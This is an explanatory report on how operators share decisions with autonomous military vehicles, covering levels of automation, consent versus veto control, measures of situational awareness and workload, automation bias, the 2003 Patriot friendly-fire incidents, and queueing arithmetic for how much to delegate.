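# Sharing decisions between operators and autonomous machines in military command and control: delegation, conditions on machine action, and situational awareness

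## What does it mean to share command with machines, and how is an operator's awareness measured?

Command and control (C2) means directing assigned forces towards a mission by deciding what they should do, giving orders, monitoring what happens and making corrections. Commanders increasingly direct drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats that can act without step-by-step orders. A mixed force combines such machines with people and crewed vehicles. The operator is the person who supervises the machines and can direct or stop them, whether they control a few vehicles, manage an air battle or command the whole force. Delegation means giving a machine authority over a task or decision within limits the operator sets.

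Delegation can make a force faster, because the machine does not have to wait for a person, but it can also leave the operator knowing less about what the force is doing. To study that trade-off, researchers need ways to describe how much the machine decides and to measure how much the operator knows.

### Dividing up a decision

Suppose an operator at a coastal air base is overseeing a dozen uncrewed vehicles on night patrol: six drones, four ground robots along the fence and two boats. A camera on Drone 4 picks up an unknown motorboat heading for the fuel pier. Several decisions follow within a minute or two. Which sensors should turn towards the motorboat? Is its crew lost, or attacking? Which vehicle should go to meet it, and which stretch of fence can go unwatched in the meantime? Should a loudspeaker warn the crew off, and when may anyone fire? The operator could make each of these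 decisions, and in principle the machine could too.

Engineers have built systems much like the one in this invented scene. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes software for defending a base with a dozen simulated vehicles. The operator calls a "play", a high-level command for a whole manoeuvre, and the software allocates vehicles, plans their routes and recommends courses of action. *Project BOAR* (2024), a factsheet from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), describes a single station for controlling uncrewed vehicles on land, in the air, and on and under the sea.

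Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, define it as a process in which a person intermittently sends commands to a computer and receives feedback from it, while the computer is connected to the thing under control. The operator in the example gives Drone 4 a task and checks on it from time to time, but does not steer it.

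The best-known scale for the machine's share of such work came out of research on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms, and ranked the possible divisions of labour from 1 to 10. Applied to the choice of a vehicle to meet the motorboat, the levels run as follows:

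1. The machine gives no help. The operator picks a vehicle and sends it.
2. The machine lists all the vehicles that could go.
3. The machine narrows the list to a few.
4. The machine recommends one.
5. The machine recommends one and sends it if the operator approves.
6. The machine picks one and sends it unless the operator vetoes the choice within a set time.
7. The machine sends one and always informs the operator afterwards.
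8. The machine sends one and informs the operator only on request.
9. The machine sends one and informs the operator only if its own rules call for a report.
10. The machine picks and sends a vehicle without regard to the operator.

The literature usually calls these levels of automation. This report calls them levels of autonomy, meaning how much of a given decision or action the machine performs without the operator. The scale combines two measures. Up to level 6, the steps differ mainly in who decides, while from 7 to 9 the machine has already acted and the steps differ only in what the operator is told.

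A single number also hides a good deal, because a decision has parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can set a different level at each. One possible design for the base looks like this:

| Stage | Task at the base | What the machine does | Approximate level |
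|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Pointing cameras and radar | Turns the sensors towards the motorboat and reports that it has done so | 7 |
| Analysing information | Judging what the motorboat is | Offers a few likely explanations | 3 |
| Choosing | Selecting a vehicle to meet it | Recommends one | 4 |
| Acting | Getting the vehicle there | Steers it and reports its route | 7 |

The ten levels describe choosing and acting, so they fit the first two stages only loosely. Cummings and colleagues still apply them to analysis, using the example of matching missiles to missions. A display that shows operators the details of every missile and mission, with light filtering, is at level 2, and one whose search algorithm narrows the possible matches is at level 3. Cummings and colleagues also cite a proposal by Miller and Parasuraman to split each stage into smaller tasks, each with its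 own level. At the base, "acting" might then divide into steering at level 7, broadcasting a warning at level 5 and firing at level 1, differences that the word "autonomous" would not convey.

### Consent, exception and the loop

Levels 5 and 6 matter most in military systems. At level 5, called management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. The two levels differ in practice when the operator does nothing. If a radio call distracts the operator for half a minute, a vehicle under management by consent stays where it is while the motorboat comes closer, but under management by exception the vehicle leaves, whether or not it was the right one to send.

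The American Patriot air-defence missile has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode. Cummings and colleagues report that operators in automatic mode have about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, and that crews typically left the system in this mode. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues attribute these friendly-fire incidents at least partly to a poor understanding of human limits in supervisory control. Patriot radars were known to show false targets when batteries stood close together, and 15 seconds was too short for operators to rule out a false target and also check by other means whether a real one was friendly.

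Military writing often describes the same distinctions in terms of a loop. An operator *in* the loop must act before the machine can complete its action (levels 1 to 5). An operator *on* the loop watches and can step in (level 6). An operator *out of* the loop has no say before the machine acts (levels 7 to 10), although a prompt report at level 7 may still allow the operator to recall the vehicle. Writers draw these borders in different places. An article on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, argues that staying in the loop "is not a binary choice" and that the real debate is about which level of automation to use.

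The phrases describe a system's design but give little information about its operator. When a system requires an operator's approval, the operator may approve an action without examining it, which is why lawyers and diplomats argue over what would make human control of weapons "meaningful". An operator who is on the loop by design can also experience the out-of-the-loop problem, a reduced ability to notice and handle trouble after automation has been doing the work.

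### Three levels of awareness

A veto is useful only if the operator can tell when an action needs one. Researchers study this knowledge as situational (or situation) awareness (SA). *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brought together 14 systematic reviews of how to measure SA, all of which referred to the three-level definition that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995.

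Level 1 is perception. The operator notices the motorboat and its heading, and sees that Drone 4 has left its patrol route to follow it. Level 2 is comprehension. The operator works out from these facts that the motorboat threatens the fuel pier and that a stretch of the base now has no cover. Level 3 is projection. The operator expects the motorboat to reach the pier in about four minutes and Drone 4 to need a recharge before then. In a mixed force, awareness covers the operator's own machines as well as the enemy, and the more the machines decide, the more of their behaviour the operator has to track.

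Moens and colleagues note that situational awareness (SA) has no universally agreed working definition, and that critics find its three levels too neatly separated for processes that feed into one another. Some researchers treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people, tools and displays rather than of one person. Team SA is the combined awareness of all the members of a group, and shared SA is the part that they have in common. A command staff could have high team SA but little shared SA if each officer knew only their own part of the battle.

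Blaming an operator's mistake on lost awareness is also circular if the mistake is the only evidence that awareness was lost. Researchers therefore need to measure awareness separately from performance. This is even more important when operators delegate, because a capable machine can complete a mission successfully while the person in charge has no idea how it did so.

### Asking the operator

The most thoroughly tested method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised. Researchers first analyse the task to find out what an operator needs to know. During the trial, they freeze the simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, blank the displays and ask questions about all three levels of awareness. They then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*,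 good questions are relevant and clear, and have answers that are plainly right or wrong.

Suppose researchers freeze the base-defence simulation two minutes after the motorboat appears. The machine has by then sent Drone 4 after it and moved Ground Robot 2 from the north fence to the pier. The operator answers eight questions:

| Level | Question | True state | Operator's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
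| 1 | Which vehicle is nearest the motorboat? | Drone 4 | Drone 4 | 1 |
| 1 | Where is the motorboat heading? | Fuel pier | Fuel pier | 1 |
| 1 | How many people are aboard? | Three | Three | 1 |
| 1 | Which vehicles have left their routes? | Drone 4 and Robot 2 | Drone 4 | 0 |
| 2 | Do the base's rules now call for a warning? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | Which part of the perimeter has no cover? | North fence | None | 0 |
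| 3 | Which vehicle will need a recharge first? | Drone 4 | Drone 7 | 0 |
| 3 | Will a patrol boat reach the pier before the motorboat does? | No | Yes | 0 |

The operator scores 75% on perception, 50% on comprehension and 0% on projection, a pattern that the overall score of 50% would hide. The table also shows how an error at one level can cause another at a higher level. For example, an operator who has missed Robot 2's departure has no reason to think the north fence is open. Eight answers from one person are very weak evidence, so a real study would use several freezes and many operators.

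Freezing an exercise is easiest in a laboratory, but military researchers have also done it in the field. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a command training exercise that paused twice a day for a questionnaire on each staff member's screen and resumed once the staff had answered. The times were fixed in advance, which is a weakness because SAGAT works better when people cannot predict when the questions will come.

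The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays on. Strybel calls it an online technique, in contrast to the offline SAGAT. Researchers ask questions one at a time, let the operator delay answering until a convenient moment, and record both whether the answer is right and how long it takes. The method is based on the idea that a competent operator does not need to remember every fact if he or she knows where to find it. If two operators were asked which part of the perimeter has no cover, response time would distinguish one who answered "the north fence" in three seconds from one who searched the map and gave the same correct answer in eleven.

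The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to judge for themselves. In its full version they rate ten items from 1 to 7 after the trial. Three items concern the demand on their attention, such as how complex and changeable the situation was. Four concern the supply of attention, such as how alert they were and how much mental capacity they had to spare. The last three concern understanding. The score is

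SART = understanding − (demand − supply),

which can run from −14 to 46. Suppose that in the invented trial the machine sends a second drone and the motorboat turns away. The operator, relieved, gives ratings that add up to 18 for understanding, 7 for demand and 20 for supply. The score is 18 − (7 − 20) = 31, three quarters of the way up the scale, from someone who could not answer either question about what would happen next.

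### Why the measures disagree

The operator in that example could have answered honestly, because people cannot lower their rating for a fact they do not know they missed, and this operator did not know that Robot 2 had moved. Moens and colleagues add that self-ratings appear to reflect confidence and workload more than awareness, and that operators rate their awareness higher when a trial has gone well. Some of the studies covered by the reviews found moderate correlations between SART and the question-based methods, but most found no statistically significant correlation. The methods also differ in timing, since SART collects one rating for a whole trial while SAGAT tests awareness at particular moments in it.

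SART remains popular because it is cheap, quick and usable outside a simulator. Cummings and colleagues observe that command and control research has traditionally relied on self-ratings. A finding that operators "felt more aware" with a new system is weaker evidence than one that they answered more questions correctly.

Question-based methods also have problems. According to Moens and colleagues, SAGAT detected the expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. The rate for SPAM was 64%. These rates assume that the expected differences existed, and much of the favourable evidence comes from reviews by Endsley, who has an obvious stake in the method. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticised an earlier synthesis by Endsley for selecting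 published results by statistical significance, which makes the link between awareness and performance look stronger than it is. A high SAGAT score is good evidence that an operator knew the answers, but weaker evidence that the operator would have acted well.

Asking operators questions can also disturb their work. Moens and colleagues report that 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload, while none of the 11 that examined SAGAT found either effect. Other reviews, however, judge SAGAT intrusive. SPAM is also biased because operators can put off a question until they are less busy, so it may miss the moments when their awareness is worst. Eye trackers do not interrupt operators, but they record only where a person looked, which helps measure perception but gives little evidence about the higher levels of awareness.

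### Workload

Workload is the effort a task demands of the person doing it. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which operators rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how poorly they think they performed. In the full version, they also see all 15 possible pairs of these items and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. An item's weight is the number of times they picked it, and the score is the weighted average of the six ratings. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average.

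If the base-defence operator gives ratings of 40, 10, 35, 35, 10 and 20, in that order, the plain average is 25. With weights of 4, 0, 4, 3, 1 and 3, the weighted average is 475 ÷ 15, or about 32. By either measure, the operator found the watch fairly easy.

Low workload is not the same as high awareness. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) examined the two separately in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, using a task in which people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection. The operator at the base had a low workload but poor awareness. A colleague who steered more of the vehicles by hand might have reported a workload of 80 and answered all eight questions correctly. SART mixes workload with awareness, because seven of its ten items concern the demand for attention and the supply of it. If a machine takes over the routing and the operator's demand rating falls from 15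 to 7 while the supply rating stays the same, the SART score rises by eight points even if the operator understands no more than before.

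## Why can delegation leave an operator less aware?

Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined the consequences in process plants and on flight decks. The remaining operators monitor the automatic system and take over when it cannot cope. By then something has usually gone wrong, so the work calls for more skill than normal, yet the operator has had less practice than someone who ran the plant by hand every day.

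Bainbridge thought the monitoring task was unreasonable too. A company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, but then asks a person to check its decisions. At the air base in the earlier example, the software might compare the position, battery charge and patrol duties of all twelve vehicles before sending one to meet the motorboat. An operator with only a few seconds cannot repeat that comparison. The operator can judge only whether the choice looks acceptable, and may not know enough to do that.

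Researchers still return to *Ironies of Automation*, although it is a short argument rather than an experiment. In *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch (2017) concluded that the problems it described had not been solved. Researchers have also distinguished several causes of the out-of-the-loop problem, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, shorter watches help a tired observer but do not restore a forgotten skill.

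### Watching instead of deciding

An operator who chooses a vehicle by hand has to find out where the vehicles are, how much charge they have and which stretch of fence each would leave uncovered. Making the decision therefore makes the operator more aware of the situation. If the software recommends Ground Robot 2 and the operator clicks "approve", the same vehicle goes to the pier, but the operator may never have thought about the north fence. Psychologists have found a similar "generation effect" in memory, where people remember material better when they produce it than when they only read it.

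According to Bainbridge, plant operators remember the results of their own predictions and decisions rather than raw readings, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a machine within seconds doesn't have time to do this.

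Endsley and Kiris tested the effect of passive work in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice. The experiment compared five levels of automation, from none to full. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide alone.

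Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed. Participants under full automation did about as well on perception questions as those who had worked unaided, but worse on comprehension questions, because they had seen the information without working out what it meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Inattention fits the results less well, because inattentive participants should have done worse on perception too. Participants who kept some role in the decision lost less awareness.

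### Declining vigilance

Operators can also lose attention when little is happening. Bainbridge cited laboratory research by Mackworth to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators log readings was a traditional way to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

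Leaving the operator with something to do may help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), 12 pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept control of weapon release. That is a small sample, and evidence from cars is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some researchers found drivers looked away from the road much more often with partial automation on, but others did not. Researchers also disagree about whether supervising the car takes a different amount of mental effort from driving it.

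Declining vigilance should matter most on long patrols and uneventful air-defence watches. It does little to explain why an operator loses track of events ten minutes into a busy battle.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it has worked well so far. How much checking is enough depends on the machine and on the operator's other work. An operator with four other tasks is right to spend less time checking a planner that makes one bad choice in a thousand than one that makes one in ten. Relying on a planner's past record becomes dangerous when conditions change, for instance when an enemy starts to jam its sensors, because the record is then a poor guide to its next decision.

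Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice or action when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose the software labels the motorboat a fishing vessel and the operator agrees, despite a camera image of armed men on deck. Psychologists call this an error of commission. If the software raises no alert about a second boat and the operator overlooks it on the radar, that is an error of omission.

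In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag, and followed some of its wrong recommendations even though fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

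There is weaker evidence of something similar with language models. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. They were describing their own habits, so the survey cannot establish whether they also missed more errors.

Operators can also trust a machine too little. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant whose operators switched to manual control at night unless managers stayed on site. She also cited an experiment by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. A commander who repeated every calculation would stay well informed but lose the time delegation is supposed to save.

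### Loss of practice

Experienced plant operators can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while inexperienced operators repeatedly overshoot and correct. Bainbridge warned that years of monitoring can turn an experienced operator into an inexperienced one. Faults then become harder to diagnose, because an odd reading could come from the plant or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

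Knowledge, like manual skill, fades when people don't use it often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants were relying on operators who had learned their trade by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. She suggested a period of hands-on control in every shift or, where that was impractical, practice on a simulator, although a simulator can't be programmed with faults that nobody has foreseen. Her final irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

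Recent medical evidence fits the warning about manual skill. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines doctors' performance at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a change in workload may explain part of the fall. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the two periods were only months apart.

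A military operator could lose practice at several tasks at once. Someone who rarely allocates vehicles may forget how to do it and what a good allocation looks like, which they would need to know to veto a bad one.

### Surprise at the machine's mode

Many automatic systems have several modes, in which the same command or display can mean different things. An operator who is wrong about the mode will mispredict the machine's next action, even with every reading in view. In a lecture on the out-of-the-loop problem, Endsley used a possible example from aviation, the Airbus A320 that descended into a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people. The pilots may have intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where their entry meant 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper path. Investigators could not establish this with certainty.

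The base-defence software could cause the same confusion if "follow" meant "keep at a distance" in patrol mode and "close in and block" in defence mode. The risk grows when the machine can change modes without an order.

Automation can also hide a developing fault from the operator. Bainbridge noted that an automatic controller may keep compensating for a failure as it grows, so the readings look normal until the controller can no longer compensate. The operator then faces a crisis that seems sudden but has been building for some time. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than decline gradually as people do.

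### Do more automated systems fail harder?

If these accounts are right, giving a machine more of the work should improve results while the machine functions and worsen them when it fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base their case for it on a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments.

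Onnasch's team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work lowest. A condition ranked higher if the machine did more of the work within a stage, or if it helped with later stages, such as choosing and acting. The team then ranked the same conditions by their results, counting conditions as tied if their results did not differ significantly. They measured how far the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for the same order. If an experiment had three degrees of automation and only the highest gave significantly better results, the other two would tie and tau would be 0.82. Tau measures how consistently results rise or fall with automation, so a high value does not mean a large effect.

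The table gives the averages and the results of three experiments. A negative figure for workload means operators found the more automated conditions easier.

| Experiment | Performance in normal running | Performance after failure | Workload | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris | No figure | −0.84 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Kaber, Onal and Endsley | +0.32 | −0.41 | −0.78 | −0.63 |
| Endsley and Kaber | +0.64 | +0.03 | +0.80 | +0.60 |
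| Average of all available experiments | +0.51 (16) | −0.34 (9) | −0.24 (12) | −0.29 (11) |

Kaber, Onal and Endsley reported their experiment with a telerobot, a robot that a person controls from a distance, in *Design of Automation for Telerobots* (2000). As predicted, participants tended to perform better in normal operation and report less workload as automation increased, but they also tended to be less aware and to do worse when the automation failed and they had to control the robot by hand.

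Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested 30 participants in a simulated control task and got a different result. Awareness was higher when the computer selected among the options. In normal operation, participants benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but this also made it harder to recover from a failure. A single ranking from less to more automation can hide such differences between the parts of a task.

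Across all the experiments, the benefit in normal running is well supported and the decline in performance after a failure is fairly well supported, but the evidence on awareness is weaker. Five of the 11 experiments found less awareness with more automation, four found no effect and two found greater awareness. The average effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, one-sided test). The team also counted errors of omission and commission as signs of lost awareness, which makes the link between awareness and performance partly circular. In the experiment where performance declined most sharply after a failure, awareness did not change significantly.

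The meta-analysis also suggests that the danger grows when automation goes from helping people gather or analyse information to helping them choose an action. At the air base, this would happen when the software went from explaining what the motorboat might be to recommending which vehicle to send. Across six experiments that compared the two kinds of automation, the average tau was +0.68 for normal running and −0.90 after a failure. However, only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and both came from the same Berlin research group. The −0.90 result therefore justifies testing the boundary further, but it is too weak to support a design rule.

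Onnasch's team found no intermediate degree of automation that had benefits without drawbacks. They recommended that operators keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions wherever manual takeover is a serious concern. Researchers have run separate comparisons to study how large that role should be in military tasks.

### The dispute over control rooms

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Licensed professionals might cope better, because they know the underlying system and have practised for emergencies. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had already grown sceptical after re-examining four control-room studies. They then tested the trade-off directly.

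Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure-relief system, in a manual condition and at three degrees of automation. During the work, a valve failed to close. Contrary to the prediction, the crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and on handling the failure did not appear.

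Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself gives wrong advice or stops. The experiment did not test this, because a valve in the plant broke while the computerised procedures kept working. A working aid could well help a crew manage a broken valve.

They also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had no measure of performance during normal operation, and they had eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a real difference. The crews' ratings of their own out-of-the-loop problems did follow the predicted trend.

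In *The Harder They Fall*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. In a separate response to Kaber, they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one may not carry over to the other.

The objection about the valve is the most damaging because it means the control-room experiment cannot refute the claim about failing aids. The experiment does rule out the broader claim that more automation always leaves operators less able to handle trouble. The self-ratings deserve less weight than Wickens and colleagues gave them, since crews who felt out of the loop did not measurably perform worse. But the sceptics are not the only ones who need to supply evidence, because eighteen mostly small experiments, with mostly student participants, are weak evidence about a trained command staff.

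Military operators will face both kinds of failure. If Drone 4's engine stops, the planning software can still work out which drone should replace it, and the control-room results give some reason for optimism about such cases. If the software misjudges the motorboat and sends vehicles to the wrong side of the base, the operator has to notice that the software is wrong. The laboratory results are more relevant to this second case, and they are more worrying.

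### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The official inquiries into the loss of a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 to Patriot missiles give a more complicated explanation than operators trusting automation too much, though the losses are a standard example of such trust.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery tracked it. According to the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the display showed it coming straight at the crew. The classification rules were broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado fit them. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

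The crew sent an electronic query to the aircraft's identification equipment and got no answer, probably because the equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide, longer than the 15 seconds that Cummings and colleagues give for the automatic mode. They fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement, and both men in the Tornado died.

The board also criticised the crew's training, which had focused on recognising generic threats and given little attention to false alarms. It judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. The crew also had little information about the other aircraft around them, because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.

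The crew's awareness was poor, mostly for reasons other than the out-of-the-loop problem. Nobody had given them a good picture of the airspace, so they could not have lost one through passive monitoring. Automation bias is also only a partial explanation, because it requires evidence that contradicts the machine, and the crew's main independent check, the query to the aircraft, seemed to confirm the computer's mistake. The clearest link to automation is the training and firing doctrine, which encouraged crews to act quickly on the computer's classification.

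On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, so this error again came before any human error.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. It found weaknesses in the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and in the links between air-defence units. It also criticised a largely automatic way of operating, designed for heavy missile attacks, in which crews learned to trust the software. Those attacks did not come, and Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If every sortie had passed a Patriot radar once, a system that misclassified only one in 10,000 would have produced about four false alarms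 alongside the nine real missiles.

The task force recommended more operator involvement and control. This could have given the Tornado's crew a better chance, particularly if the Patriot operators had learned to suspect false alarms and wait before firing. But even with full manual control, a Patriot crew that lacked the same communications and saw the same symbol on the screen would have had little reason to think the approaching object was a friendly aircraft.

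## How much of a decision should be delegated?

Operators cannot approve every machine decision when the pace is high enough, even though doing so might seem the safest way to stay informed. A short calculation gives the maximum pace at which they can.

### The arithmetic of approval

If decisions arrive at a rate λ and each review takes a time t, the operator is busy for a share λt of the time. Suppose that during an attack on the air base the software proposes four actions a minute, and the operator needs 20 seconds, or a third of a minute, to check each one. The share is 4 × 1/3 = 1.33, so the operator would need to do 80 seconds of work every minute. After ten minutes, the operator would have answered 30 of the 40 proposals, and ten would still be waiting.

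A share just below 1 would not solve the problem, because proposals do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly t to review, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

average wait = ρt / 2(1 − ρ), where ρ = λt.

If each review takes 20 seconds, the average wait is 10 seconds when the operator is busy 50% of the time, 23 seconds at 70%, and 90 seconds at 90%.

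Researchers who study the control of several vehicles often use 0.7 as a practical limit. At that share, the operator can review 2.1 proposals a minute, so the machine has to decide the other 1.9, or nearly half. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the operator spends no time on delegated decisions. If the operator looks at each of them for m seconds, the number to delegate each minute, d, has to satisfy

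20(4 − d) + md = 42, which gives d = 38 / (20 − m).

If the operator spends five seconds checking each delegated decision, the number that must be delegated rises from 1.9 to 2.5. At ten seconds it rises to 3.8, and above 10.5 seconds the operator exceeds the limit even after delegating everything. Delegation therefore saves time only if the operator examines delegated decisions much less carefully than the others.

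The figure of 0.7 is a rule of thumb. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, found that vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busy for more of the time, and that a simulation matched experimental data better once it included this relationship. This supports keeping a margin but does not by itself put the limit at 0.7. A sensible margin also depends on how long a decision can wait. A 23-second wait hardly matters for a routine patrol but could be too long if a motorboat is heading for the fuel pier.

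Similar arithmetic estimates how many vehicles one operator can control, a number researchers call fan-out. If a vehicle can run by itself for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 100/20 + 1 = 6 vehicles. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) also counts the time vehicles spend waiting because the operator is busy or has not noticed that they need help. If each vehicle waited 30 seconds, the estimate would fall to 100/(20 + 30) + 1 = 3.

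In a simulation, including the time vehicles spent waiting for the operator reduced the predicted number of vehicles one person could control by up to 67%. The main source of delay was the operator's loss of situational awareness. Under management by exception, the prediction still fell by 36%. More automation can shorten the queue for the operator's attention, but a vehicle also waits if the operator does not know it is in trouble.

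According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from 2 to 12, partly because most experiments mix watching vehicles with intervening. In that study, 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated road vehicles without intervening. Stewart Birrell of Coventry University concluded that five vehicles kept operations efficient without overwhelming the operator. A military operator who also has to choose targets and change routes could probably manage fewer.

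### Approval or veto?

The arithmetic gives the number of decisions an operator cannot review, but it does not determine whether the machine should hold them for approval (management by consent) or carry them out unless the operator intervenes (management by exception). Several experiments have compared these approaches or close variants.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested 12 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, nine of them air force officers or officer cadets. Each participant supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences, with 19 targets to destroy in 30 minutes. New threats, cancelled targets and breakdowns forced 7 changes of plan in the easier session and 13 in the harder one.

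Three people worked at each of four levels of autonomy. At level 1, operators had a table of times and targets, and at level 2 they had a coloured timeline. At level 4, the software also highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended which strikes to postpone. At level 6, it armed and fired the weapons itself, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

The level of delegation did not significantly affect scores in the easier session. In the harder one, the veto group did best and the group with recommendations did worst. The group with recommendations could ask headquarters to postpone a strike, and kept asking even when it was too late for a request to succeed. While trying to improve the whole schedule, they neglected drones that needed help immediately.

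Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, blamed the poor result on the display, which drew attention to future conflicts, including unlikely ones, but did not show how postponing one strike would affect the rest. They redesigned it so that operators could see the effects of a delay before requesting one. The result is therefore evidence against one planning aid, but only weak evidence against machine recommendations in general. It also doesn't isolate the effect of requiring consent, because the group with recommendations had to arm and fire by hand, while the veto group did not.

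The veto group also made some serious errors that its high scores did not reflect. Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target, announcing the change with a message and a sound. Participants destroyed eight cancelled targets in total, seven of them in the harder sessions. The manual and veto groups made more of these errors than the other two, although the numbers were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

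Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, suspected automation bias in the veto group, who seemed content to let the computer fire without checking its targets against the latest orders. But the manual group, who fired every weapon themselves, had the worst record. Overwork could explain their errors and may also explain some of the veto group's. The veto group answered questions from headquarters no faster than the manual group, which suggests that they had no more attention to spare.

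Two earlier studies were more favourable to requiring the operator's consent. As Cummings and Mitchell summarise them, Ruff, Narayanan, Draper and colleagues had operators control up to four simulated drones manually, by consent or by exception. Consent had significant advantages over manual control. It also produced the best performance and awareness in the 2002 study, but the 2004 follow-up found no such difference. Cummings and Mitchell objected that each condition applied one level of automation to the whole job, so the results could not show which part of it benefited.

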